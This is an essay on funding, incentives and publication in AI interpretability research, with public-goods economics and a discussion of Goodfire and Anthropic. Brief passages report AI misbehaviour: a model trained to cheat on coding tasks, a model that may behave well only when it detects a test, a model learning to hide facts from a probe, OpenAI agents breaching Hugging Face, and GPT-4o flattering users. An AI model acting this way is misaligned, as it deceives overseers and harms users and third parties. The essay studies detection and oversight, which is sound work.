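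The hardest problem he raises is proving that a model has no mechanism for deception. Researchers may find one, but if they don't, they may have missed it. He asks whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model. One reader replied that if they understood 99.9%, they could run only that part. Another answered that existing explanations account for perhaps 20 to 50% of even the tiny parts of models they address. Nanda added that reconstructed activations can carry information nobody has noticed, and that many rules of thumb that each make sense might combine into something that doesn't.

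Nanda still sees value in the work because internal methods may fail in different cases from tests of behaviour, so using both makes deception harder. In one small example, OpenAI's toxic persona feature became more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks, although that model scored 0% on the main misalignment test. Nanda is also unsure how far his pessimism extends, because large numbers of AIs doing research might find methods that people have not.

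The field is far from meeting his standard for high reliability, perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. To be 95% confident that a detector misses fewer than one deceptive model in 1,000, researchers would have to test it on about 3,000 independent examples without a miss. They would also need honest models to count false alarms, and the deceptive ones would have to resemble those that might arise by accident. *AuditBench*, with 14 planted habits across 56 models, is a start, but a detector could succeed on all 56 and still miss 5% of such cases.

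## Who paid for the research before it earned anything

Interpretability methods are hard to sell because they can't yet guarantee anything, and for most of the field's history companies and their investors paid for research that brought in no money. Anthropic was one of these companies, and it published its results anyway. In a November 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), Dario Amodei said the company's interpretability work had had "no commercial application whatsoever" for three or four years, almost the company's entire existence, and still had none apart from some early trials.

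### The race to the top

Amodei used interpretability as an example of a "race to the top", his term for Anthropic's strategy of making its competitors behave more responsibly. Anthropic publicly does something good for safety, which attracts researchers who are choosing between job offers. Amodei encourages them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Competitors then set up similar teams, some because the work inspires them and others because they don't want to look irresponsible. Anthropic loses its advantage and has to find something else to do better.

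The dates don't fit this account very well. Olah had already done this work at Google and OpenAI, so Anthropic's two main competitors had paid for it before Anthropic existed. Tom McGrath founded DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team before he helped start Goodfire in 2024. Nanda, who now runs that team, previously worked at Anthropic. The research seems to have spread largely because people changed jobs.

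Anthropic may still have made its competitors' teams larger or more ambitious. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders in 2024, after Anthropic's 2023 study. But researchers often adopt promising methods from elsewhere, so this shows scientific influence, not necessarily concern about reputation. Hiring records or testimony from the managers who approved the budgets would be better evidence. In the interview, Amodei offers only his own impression. Five months later, he urged both competitors to put more resources into interpretability, so he evidently thought they were still investing too little.

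A clearer case of imitation came in September 2026, when Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that they had nothing like an employee's access. Apollo's team of six has four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks.

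Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

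Anthropic's example evidently influenced Altman's promise, but OpenAI was also under political pressure after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessments also support its commitments under a White House accord. The episode exposes a weakness in Amodei's argument, because a company can match a competitor's promise and then deliver less. It could also set up an interpretability team and never let the team's findings delay a release.

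### What a company gains from basic research

Economists had long wondered why companies pay for basic research when competitors can read the results for free. Nathan Rosenberg, in *Why Do Firms Do Basic Research (With Their Own Money)?* (1990), pointed to the advantage of being first to use a discovery and to the contacts researchers make with other scientists. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in *Innovation and Learning* (1989) that research also helps a company recognise and use results from elsewhere, an ability they called absorptive capacity.

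Transcoders are a good example of absorptive capacity. Anyone could read the 2024 work on transcoder circuits, but a company without interpretability researchers could have done little with it. Anthropic built its circuit-tracing method on that work within about a year.

Anthropic can also use its methods first, on models whose weights nobody else has, and publishing a method does not give competitors access to those models. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, it could test whether the model behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested.

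Amodei himself mentions recruits and reputation. A more cynical version of the recruitment motive is that interpretability prepares young researchers for well-paid commercial work by teaching them to run experiments on large models. This may help explain why so many newcomers choose the subject, but it is a much weaker explanation of why a company would pay senior researchers for years, since the company could hire engineers for commercial work directly.

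Any of these motives can coexist with a sincere wish to make AI safer. Anthropic's decision to publish doesn't show which of them led to it, because publishing attracts recruits, improves the company's reputation and helps other safety researchers. A company's choices would reveal more when its motives conflict, for example when an interpretability result gives it a reason to delay a profitable model.

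### Amodei's race against capabilities

In his April 2025 essay, Amodei argued that many of the risks of AI come from not knowing how it works. Developers can't predict harmful behaviour reliably, and they discover ways around a model's safeguards only by trial and error. He also thought interpretability might settle part of the dispute over whether AI will deceive people or seek power. The theoretical arguments that it will do so convince some people and strike others as laughable, and he thought evidence from inside a model was the most likely way to prove the danger.

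He worried that the evidence would come too late. He thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. He said he would bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. By his estimates, the AI could arrive three to nine years before the tools for checking it.

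To narrow this gap, Amodei proposed that more researchers work on interpretability and that governments require AI companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release. He also supported restricting chip exports to China, hoping this would give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could spend on interpretability. Even two full years would not close the three-year gap, but Amodei argued that partial progress would still help because every advance makes some problems easier to find.

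He set a nearer goal for Anthropic itself, that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the essay he doesn't define a problem or explain how anyone would know that most had been found. Nobody knows how many problems a real model has, but planting problems in models gives a rough idea of how many can be detected. In *AuditBench*, the AI investigator missed the planted flaw more than half the time, even on the models where tools that use internals helped. Human experts might do better, but this is not yet reliable detection of most problems, even planted ones.

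By Amodei's account, Anthropic had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet when he set the goal, and he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the researchers had found at most about 3% of them. An auditor may not need the rest, but someone would have to show that it does not include the important problems.

Anthropic has only weeks left if "by 2027" means before the year starts, and only a year if it means before the year ends. Cammarata's claim that most neurons are readable has made some people more hopeful, but Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, which takes the claim seriously, describes mechanistic interpretability as "very far from being solved". On the published evidence, Anthropic has not reached the goal and would need much better audit results to reach it in 2027.

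Amodei also wrote in the essay that Anthropic would try to use interpretability to gain a unique commercial advantage, especially in industries where customers will pay for explanations. His example is mortgage lending, where lenders can't use some AI models because the law requires them to explain their decisions. He told competitors that if they didn't want Anthropic to have this advantage, they should invest in interpretability too.

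This gives competitors a financial as well as a reputational reason to join the race, but only if they believe the product will work. Anthropic's attribution graphs gave its researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A lender that has to explain every refusal would need a far higher success rate and would also have to show that the explanations were right.

### Grants and public money

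Researchers outside the companies depend more on grants. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the UK AI Security Institute have all supported interpretability research. According to Astral Codex Ten, "tens of millions of dollars" went into the field after the first successes with sparse autoencoders, but this figure does not separate grants from company budgets.

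That is plausible for a field of this size. In July 2025 Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, guessed in *On Optimism for Interpretability* that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on interpretability full time. If each cost $500,000 a year in pay and computing, an assumed but not extravagant figure, the field would have cost less than $75 million a year.

The main argument for public money is that companies will neglect research that doesn't pay soon. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends that the US government make interpretability a strategic priority and fund it through the NSF and DARPA, the military's research agency. It suggests grants, prizes, tax credits and advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product if someone develops it. Agencies could also be the first customers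 for interpretability software and favour more interpretable AI systems when they buy.

A promise to buy interpretable AI requires a test of what counts as interpretable, whereas a grant requires only a promising proposal. The Federation of American Scientists' memo acknowledges that ranking systems by interpretability is currently difficult and suggests that the government help develop standard measures. Amodei opposed making companies run interpretability checks for much the same reason, since it wasn't clear what a law should require them to do. Measures of explanation quality have often misled researchers, so grants for basic research look like the safer use of public money for now.

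The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a DARPA-led programme on interpretability and related subjects, but it did not provide the money. Congress still has to approve the agencies' budgets.

### Goodfire and the arrival of venture capital

Goodfire was the first company to raise large sums specifically to sell mechanistic interpretability. McGrath started it in San Francisco in 2024 with Ho and Dan Balsam, who had worked together at RippleMatch, a recruiting company. It is a public benefit corporation, which means it has a stated public purpose besides making a profit.

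| Date | Funding round | Amount | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Seed | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners |
| April 2025 | Series A | $50 million | Menlo Ventures |
| February 2026 | Series B | $150 million | B Capital |

The figures come from Business Wire's *Goodfire Raises $7M to Break Open the Black Box of Generative AI* and Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* and *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. Goodfire's three rounds raised $207 million in total, and the last valued the company at $1.25 billion. At the invented cost above, $207 million would have paid for the whole field at its mid-2025 size for more than two years.

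Anthropic took part in Goodfire's second round. Amodei called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable, according to Silicon Valley Daily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025). Anthropic invested only $1 million, or 2% of the round, and it was the company's first direct investment in another startup, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*.

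Goodfire's first platform, Ember, let customers read and change the features inside a model. Its newer platform, Silico, includes AI agents that run experiments and costs companies $1,000 per user per month. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, projects with Goodfire's own researchers can cost more than $1 million, and the company plans special prices and grants for safety researchers.

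At that price, Goodfire would need more than 8,000 users to earn $100 million a year from Silico. Ho guessed that the field had fewer than 150 full-time researchers in 2025, so the company has to attract ordinary machine-learning engineers or rely on large projects. This may be why it presents interpretability mainly as a way to build better models, with safety as one of several benefits.

### New knowledge from models of biology

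Some of Goodfire's most distinctive projects use models trained on scientific data. A model that predicts DNA sequences well may have learned something biologists don't know, and interpretability could extract it. McGrath had already helped show that this can work in chess, when researchers found new concepts in the game-playing program AlphaZero and taught them to a grandmaster.

Goodfire found that it could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, the Arc Institute's model of DNA. Biologists already know the tree, so this was a check on the method rather than a discovery. Patrick Hsu, one of the institute's founders, went further in the funding announcement, saying that Goodfire's tools had extracted "novel biological concepts". Goodfire also works with the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, on models of the genome.

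Goodfire's strongest claim is that it found a new class of biomarkers, or measurable signs, of Alzheimer's disease by examining a model built by Prima Mente. Prima Mente studies epigenetics, the chemical changes that affect how genes work without altering the DNA sequence. Goodfire calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model that people can adapt to many tasks).

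The claim comes from a company announcing a funding round, and the biomarkers will be medically useful only if they work in new groups of patients and improve on existing tests. But researchers can test a proposed biomarker on patients even if they have misunderstood how the model uses it, whereas they often have no outside fact to check an explanation of a language model against.

### What the sceptics doubt

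The most obvious commercial doubt is whether customers need to look inside a model. In *AxBench*, asking for a concept in the prompt steered models much better than sparse autoencoders did. A company that can fix its chatbot by adding a few sentences to the prompt has little reason to pay for a research project, so Goodfire has to find problems where prompting fails.

Monitoring may be one of them. In *Understand and debug your AI model*, Goodfire claims that one of its methods cost about 90 times less per intervention than using a language model as a judge, without hurting results on standard benchmarks. It also says that feedback from a model's internals produced about 30% more viable candidate materials. Both figures are the company's own, but the first is plausible if the method relies on probes, which are far cheaper to run than a second model.

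Goodfire's work on training raises a different objection. The company says it used interpretability in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to halve the number of false statements a language model invented. That would appeal to customers, but Amodei had warned developers to be very hesitant about training models directly on interpretability results. He compares interpretability to an exam that a model should not be able to study for.

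Suppose a probe detects invented facts, and training rewards the model whenever the probe finds none. The model can learn to stop inventing facts or to represent them in a way the probe misses. The probe's readings would be the same in both cases, so developers would need an independent check. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Balsam also thinks some training techniques are too risky to use, but he believes developers will ultimately have to control what models learn during training because monitoring alone won't be enough. The two positions are compatible if developers keep some tools out of training and use them only for testing.

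People also question Goodfire's independence. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke several times with Goodfire in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI was trying to work out how its AI had caused security breaches. One senior OpenAI executive suggested buying the company for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation, but there was no deal. IT之家, which relays The Information's account, says Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and had several AI developers as customers.

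The price OpenAI considered is evidence that a leading developer expected interpretability to be valuable, but it is not evidence that the methods already work. When Cammarata's essay appeared in October, some OpenAI employees called it a historic moment. But one observer quoted by Mowshowitz noticed that interpretability researchers, including OpenAI's Leo Gao, were saying it was "fine".

Goodfire is one of the four outside assessors, and its researchers now work inside OpenAI. They monitor training runs and help correct unwanted behaviour, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own staff. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, though he is glad OpenAI is getting more help with interpretability. A contractor can find serious problems, but it has a reason not to embarrass its client. Goodfire has said it will publish some of what it learns. Outsiders will be better able to judge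 its independence once they see whether it publishes findings unwelcome to OpenAI.

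## Whether understanding model internals is a public good

Interpretability research can benefit people who never paid for it. Economists call a good public if it is non-rival, meaning one person's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can readily keep people from using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives national defence as a standard example, since protecting Bob doesn't reduce Sally's protection and nobody could exclude her from it. A good can be public whether a government or a company provides it.

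A grain of rice fails both tests, which makes it a private good. A film in a cinema fails only the second. Many people can watch it together, but the cinema can turn away anyone without a ticket. Economists call a good like this a club good.

Paul Samuelson set out the modern theory of public goods in 1954 in two and a half pages, as Pickhardt (2009) notes in *Fifty Years after Samuelson's “The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure”*. Samuelson defined a public good only by non-rivalry, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others. Richard Musgrave added non-excludability, meaning that nobody can be kept from using the good, in 1959. Knowledge is always non-rival. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) quotes an old comparison with a candle, which can light another candle without growing dimmer. But knowledge is non-excludable only if its owner releases it.

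Samuelson also worked out how much of a public good a society should pay for. Everyone uses the same unit, so the benefits to all users count together:

benefit to user 1 + benefit to user 2 + … = cost of one more unit

Suppose ten laboratories could all use the results of four studies that cost 5 each. The first study is worth 2 to each laboratory, the second 1, the third 0.5 and the fourth 0.3. The summed benefits are 20, 10, 5 and 3, so under the rule only the first three are worth funding. *Samuelsons rule for public goods* (2017), a set of university lecture notes, presents the rule as giving the best level of provision under ideal conditions. In practice, raising the money has its own costs.

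### Ten laboratories and one result

Left to themselves, the ten laboratories may not pay for even the first study. It would cost 5 and be worth 2 to each laboratory, so the group would come out 15 ahead, but a laboratory that paid for it alone would lose 3. If they split the cost equally, each would pay 0.5 and come out 1.5 ahead. But a laboratory would gain the full 2 if it let the other nine pay and read the published result for free, and if all ten wait for the others to pay, nobody does the study.

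Now suppose that one laboratory would gain 6 instead of 2. It pays for the study itself, because it still comes out 1 ahead. But if publishing the result would help its competitors and cost it 2, it would end up with a loss of 1, so it keeps the result secret. Secrecy saves the laboratory 2 but deprives the other nine of a total of 18.

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explained why markets produce too little information and also underuse what they produce. Once information exists, the best price for it is the cost of passing it on, which is often close to zero, but at that price nobody earns anything by producing it. Inventors can earn something by charging for information or keeping it secret, but then too few people use it.

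Selling information is also awkward. Buyers can't judge its value until they see it, and then they no longer need to pay. To sell a secret method for finding hidden objectives in models, a company would have to prove that the method works without revealing how. Using information also tends to reveal it, and employees take it with them when they change jobs, which interpretability researchers have often done.

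Arrow expected markets to underinvest most in basic research, because its results are useful mainly for further research and their value is hard to guess in advance. The risk of failure makes the underinvestment worse. Insurance against failed research would weaken the incentive to succeed, so the best protection a market offers against that risk is a large company with many projects, each small compared with its revenue. Google fit that description fairly well in 2015, when Olah's work there began.

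Richard Nelson had made a similar argument in 1959. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (Nelson, 2006), he still thought universities and public laboratories were generally better places for basic research because they were more used to making their findings public. But he had come to think that "market failure" explains too little. Universities have their own traditions and reasons for doing science, and do not exist simply to repair markets.

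The example of the ten laboratories also needs correcting, because companies have published interpretability research for years. Suppose that publishing also brings the laboratory recruits and a better reputation, together worth 3. It now earns 6 − 5 − 2 + 3 = 2 if it publishes and 1 if it doesn't, so it publishes. If the result becomes commercially valuable and publishing loses the laboratory 5 instead of 2, it would earn 6 − 5 − 5 + 3 = −1 by publishing, so it keeps the result secret.

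Commercial success could therefore ease the funding shortage but also make secrecy more common. Anthropic and Goodfire both hope to profit from interpretability. They still publish their research, but doing so could now hurt them more commercially.

### What is public and what is not

Interpretability research produces several kinds of goods, and they do not all pass the same tests.

| Output | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can the owner keep people out? | Type of good |
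|---|---|---|---|
| A published method | No | No, unless a patent covers it | Public |
| Free code, trained dictionaries and open weights | No | Not after release | Public |
| An unpublished finding about a closed model | No | Yes | Club |
| Computing time on a model whose weights stay private | Yes, when demand is high | Yes | Club, or private when crowded |
| A more reliable product | Mostly yes, because each use takes computing power | Yes | Private |
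| A lower risk of harm to everyone | No | No | Public |

Activation patching is a public good even though few people have the skills and chips to use it on a large model, just as a lighthouse is a public good even though it is useful only to people with boats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an alternative definition, by the philosopher Angela Kallhoff, that makes this explicit. Under her definition, access is open as long as nobody restricts it to a list of permitted users.

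Patents could change that. In 1959 Nelson assumed that nobody could patent the findings of basic science, but he later found he was wrong. About a century ago, an American court allowed a patent on purified adrenaline on the grounds that adrenaline is never pure in nature. Patents on isolated genes followed the same reasoning. Nelson objects most to patents on things researchers need for further research, because some owners have used such patents to shut out competitors. A patent on a basic interpretability method could do similar damage.

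The field's free tools include Nanda's TransformerLens software library and Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on its open Gemma 2 models. These tools save other researchers from repeating expensive work. Training a cross-layer transcoder for a model with 9 billion parameters takes about 3,800 chip hours, which would cost about $11,400 at an assumed $3 an hour. If 100 groups each trained their own, they would spend about $1.14 million on something that one group could train and share.

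Companies decide whether to release such tools, but they can't easily withdraw them because other people have copies. By contrast, Neuronpedia, the website for exploring features, needs servers, which can become crowded, and its owners could start charging or require a login. Software also needs upkeep as models change, and everyone who uses a free library would rather someone else maintained it. A free tool can therefore become useless because nobody pays to keep it working.

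Very few parties, often only the developer, can see an unpublished finding about a closed model. The developer sometimes shares it with outside assessors, usually under an agreement that limits what they can publish. If the developer publishes the finding, everyone can read it, but outsiders still can't check it without access to the model.

Safety is partly a private good and partly a public one. If interpretability makes a chatbot invent fewer facts, the developer can charge customers for the improvement. But if it prevents an AI system from attacking someone else's computers, the potential victims benefit without being customers, so the developer has less reason to pay for the research.

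Suppose that ten developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster that harms everyone. The chance of at least one disaster is about 9.6%. If one developer eliminates its own risk with a method it keeps secret, the chance falls to 8.6%. If it instead publishes a method that only halves the risk, and all ten use it, the chance falls to 4.9%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why even a weak method can be worth sharing when the harm would reach everyone.

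But understanding a model doesn't make anyone safer until somebody acts on it. Potts wrote in August 2025 that he still had no success story to point to in safety. His example is an episode in which GPT-4o flattered its users to an extreme degree. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody traced it to a circuit or set of activations. Anthropic's later steering test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a better example of interpretability helping with safety, though it helped the company judge a risk rather than remove one.

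### Access without copying the weights

Many of the field's best-known results concern Claude, and nobody outside Anthropic can repeat those experiments without its permission. Outsiders can try the same method on an open model, as Hugging Face did with the J-space. That tests whether the method works on other models, but not whether Anthropic's measurements on Claude were right.

Closed models also affect what researchers study. Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, reported that research on models that reason in writing was concentrating on DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, even though OpenAI had released such models earlier and, in their view, had better ones. Researchers could inspect R1 because DeepSeek had published its weights, which OpenAI had not done for its own reasoning models. The resulting knowledge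 was public, but it was mostly about R1.

They proposed a compromise based on the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service that Bau directs. A researcher who wanted to patch an activation in a closed model would proceed roughly like this:

1. The researcher writes a short program that specifies which activations to record or change.
2. The program travels to the secure system that holds the weights and runs there alongside the model.
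3. The researcher receives the result, such as how much the score for "basketball" changed.
4. The model's owner monitors the requests and limits how much data anyone can download.

Bau and colleagues compare NDIF's approach to the web, where a company keeps its server code secret but anyone can inspect the code that reaches the browser. NDIF lets users inspect a model's calculations without releasing its weights. An ordinary chat service shows only the model's text, while publishing the weights lets anyone copy the model.

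The download limit matters because a model is a large file, so a limit slows down anyone trying to steal it. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. If each account could download one gigabyte a day, a thief who found a way to read the weights would need 140 days to copy them, but 140 accomplices with separate accounts could do it in one. The owner would have to watch for coordinated use as well as large downloads. Competitors might also use recorded activations to train an imitation, even if they never obtained the weights.

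The proposal is technically promising, but it relies on developers' consent. A company could offer access only to its older models, or withdraw access after an embarrassing result. Bau and colleagues recognised part of this problem and called for stable, neutral terms of access. They asked the US government to give NDIF and similar projects lasting funds, to set aside computing power for interpretability research, and to create a working group on standards at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

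Both Bau and McGrath, who co-founded Goodfire, stood to benefit from these recommendations. Their claim that the right tools can solve any mystery inside a model goes well beyond the evidence, because existing methods leave out so much. The narrower argument for access is stronger, because other scientists can't correct a mistake in an experiment they can't repeat.

### Could publishing do harm?

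Once an interpretability method is public, anyone can use it, whether to make AI safer or more powerful. People who think AI is already advancing too fast would therefore consider some of the spillover from interpretability harmful.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, raised this objection in 2023. He supports interpretability research and thought the field was not yet close to dangerous insights. But he expected that if researchers ever learned enough to make a real difference to safety, they would find major improvements in capability first. At that point he wanted them to share their work only among people committed to not using it to build stronger models.

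Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan described three ways the harm could happen. A finding could improve a model directly, inspire someone to design a better one, or help engineers test their changes faster. They suggested showing the riskiest results to a small trusted group first and publishing the rest widely. Nobody can take a result back once it is on the internet. A few findings probably account for most of the effect, so a good record with minor papers is little evidence that a major one will be safe.

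Their post, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, started a long argument. One commenter wanted to understand AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, well enough to rewrite its method by hand as ordinary code. Understanding models that well would help people improve them as well as control them, and the commenter doubted that anyone could separate the two in advance, just as quantum mechanics can't be neatly divided into one part for reactors and another for bombs. On this view, interpretability has been harmless so far only because it hasn't worked very well.

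People on both sides also point out that far more researchers work on capabilities than on interpretability. One commenter concluded that publishing is clearly good because it helps the smaller field proportionally much more. In a later discussion, *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, another drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that with so many people trying to improve models, someone will use any new insight to do so.

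Whether to publish depends on how much safety and capabilities researchers would each gain from one more idea, not on how many of each there are. According to a reply in the same discussion, another way to make models more capable adds little if many already exist, whereas a single workable approach to a hard safety problem could be extremely valuable. That favours publication, provided the finding helps with the safety problem.

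That discussion concerned H3, a language model design from December 2022. For a text of n tokens, the work done by attention in an ordinary transformer grows with n², while the corresponding work in H3 grows with n log n. If a text grows from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, attention takes 100 times as much work and H3's alternative only about 13 times as much. The developers of H3 and of Hyena, a design that builds on H3, both cited the Anthropic study of induction heads as an inspiration.

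This shows that interpretability can inspire work on capabilities, but that work may not lead to lasting improvements. One participant in the discussion knew of other such cases but was not aware of any that had contributed to the best models or kept its advantage as models grew. New designs often look good in the paper that introduces them but then perform worse than a larger version of a simpler design.

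Potts views the same history more favourably. He lists H3 among the field's successes, along with the related BASED design and register tokens, which improved image transformers. An older example is from 2013, when Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a new method for explaining image classifiers to find a better classifier. Potts wants more results like these and advises the field to depend less on AI safety. He and the critics of publication agree that interpretability can improve models, but disagree about whether to welcome those improvements.

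An October 2024 post, *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, suggests that companies may support interpretability because it helps them find ways to make models more capable. The post compares this to the space race, which took up 4.4% of the US federal budget at its peak. Landing a rocket on a chosen part of the Moon requires much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. A commenter replied that nobody had yet used interpretability for a major advance that would not have happened otherwise.

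That reply was reasonable in 2024, but it needs rechecking now that Goodfire sells interpretability as a way to build better models. Goodfire's reported improvements are not a major advance in capabilities. However, outsiders can't see what the largest developers do with these methods internally, and a company that gained an important advantage from them would have good reason not to mention it.

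Secrecy also has drawbacks. One participant in the 2023 debate compared interpretability tools to early cars, which became good through thousands of small improvements by the people who used them. He would accept AI capabilities arriving six months earlier if, five years on, everyone could look inside their models fairly easily and did so. Someone who expects those six months to decide between safety and disaster would refuse that trade.

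The history of sparse autoencoders supports publication. Outside researchers with access to open models exposed many of the technique's weaknesses. If only a trusted group had known about the method, they might have spent much longer improving reconstruction scores. On the evidence so far, publishing by default, with a review of unusually powerful findings, seems better than general secrecy. Soares could accept much of this, since his case for secrecy depends on the field becoming far more successful than it is.

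### Ways to pay for the research and share it

In the example of the ten laboratories, the right remedy depends on whether one of them would do the study without a grant. When the study is worth only 2 to each laboratory, a grant of slightly more than 3 is enough to persuade one to do it, and the funder can require publication in return. When one laboratory would gain 6 and do the study anyway, a grant for the research changes nothing, so the funder should pay for publication instead. If recruits and reputation play no part, slightly more than 2 would persuade the laboratory to release a result worth 18 to the others.

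A tax credit is less precise. The laboratory that gains 2 would start the study only if the credit covered more than 60% of the cost. The one that gains 6 would collect the credit for research it had already planned and could still keep the result secret. A government could limit the credit to published research, but then it would have to check what each company had published.

Prizes move the risk from the funder to the researcher. Suppose the study costs 5 and succeeds half the time. A laboratory that would gain 2 from success expects to gain 1 on average, so it needs a grant of 4. A prize would have to be 8, because the laboratory has only a 50% chance of winning it. The funder's average cost is the same, but laboratories that dislike risk would demand more than 8, and small ones might not have the money to start. Prizes therefore suit researchers who can afford to fail, on problems with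 a clear test of success.

Governments can also create demand by buying interpretable systems. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that agencies treat poor understanding of a system as part of its cost. If an opaque system costs $100 million and an interpretable one costs $110 million, an agency that expects the opaque system's unexplained failures to cost an extra $15 million should buy the interpretable one. But agencies should wait to do this until they can reliably tell which system is interpretable.

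The memo also proposes agreements under which agencies, AI companies and interpretability groups search for security weaknesses together and try to fix them. These agreements could work sooner, because researchers would have a definite problem to solve. The public would benefit from safer systems, but many of the findings would probably stay secret for security reasons, so the knowledge would remain a club good.

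Disclosure rules cost a government little, but their effect depends on what they cover. Amodei favours requiring companies to disclose how they use interpretability before releasing a model, which would let outsiders compare their practices. Requiring companies to publish every finding could discourage research. The laboratory that gains 6 would lose 1 by doing the study and publishing the result, so it might not do the study at all. This risk is smaller for tests that a company has to run before a release anyway.

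Shared access lowers the cost of research. If computing power and access to a suitable model account for 4 of the study's cost of 5, and a public service provides both, any of the ten laboratories would pay the remaining 1 to gain 2. Arrow similarly argued in 1962 that renting out the necessary equipment would let funders support talented individuals as well as firms. A service like NDIF could provide such access for interpretability research, which would also make results on closed models easier to check. For basic methods, grants that require publication still seem the simplest remedy.

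Companies could also pay for research jointly, through an institute that publishes its results. If three of the ten laboratories split the cost of 5, each would pay about 1.67 for a gain of 2 and come out 0.33 ahead. Two laboratories couldn't cover the cost, because their combined gain is only 4. But every laboratory would rather be one of the seven that pay nothing, and each has a reason to understate how much the result is worth to it. A government could make agreement easier by offering to pay 2 if the laboratories raise the other 3. Two laboratories could then fund the research by paying 1.5 each.
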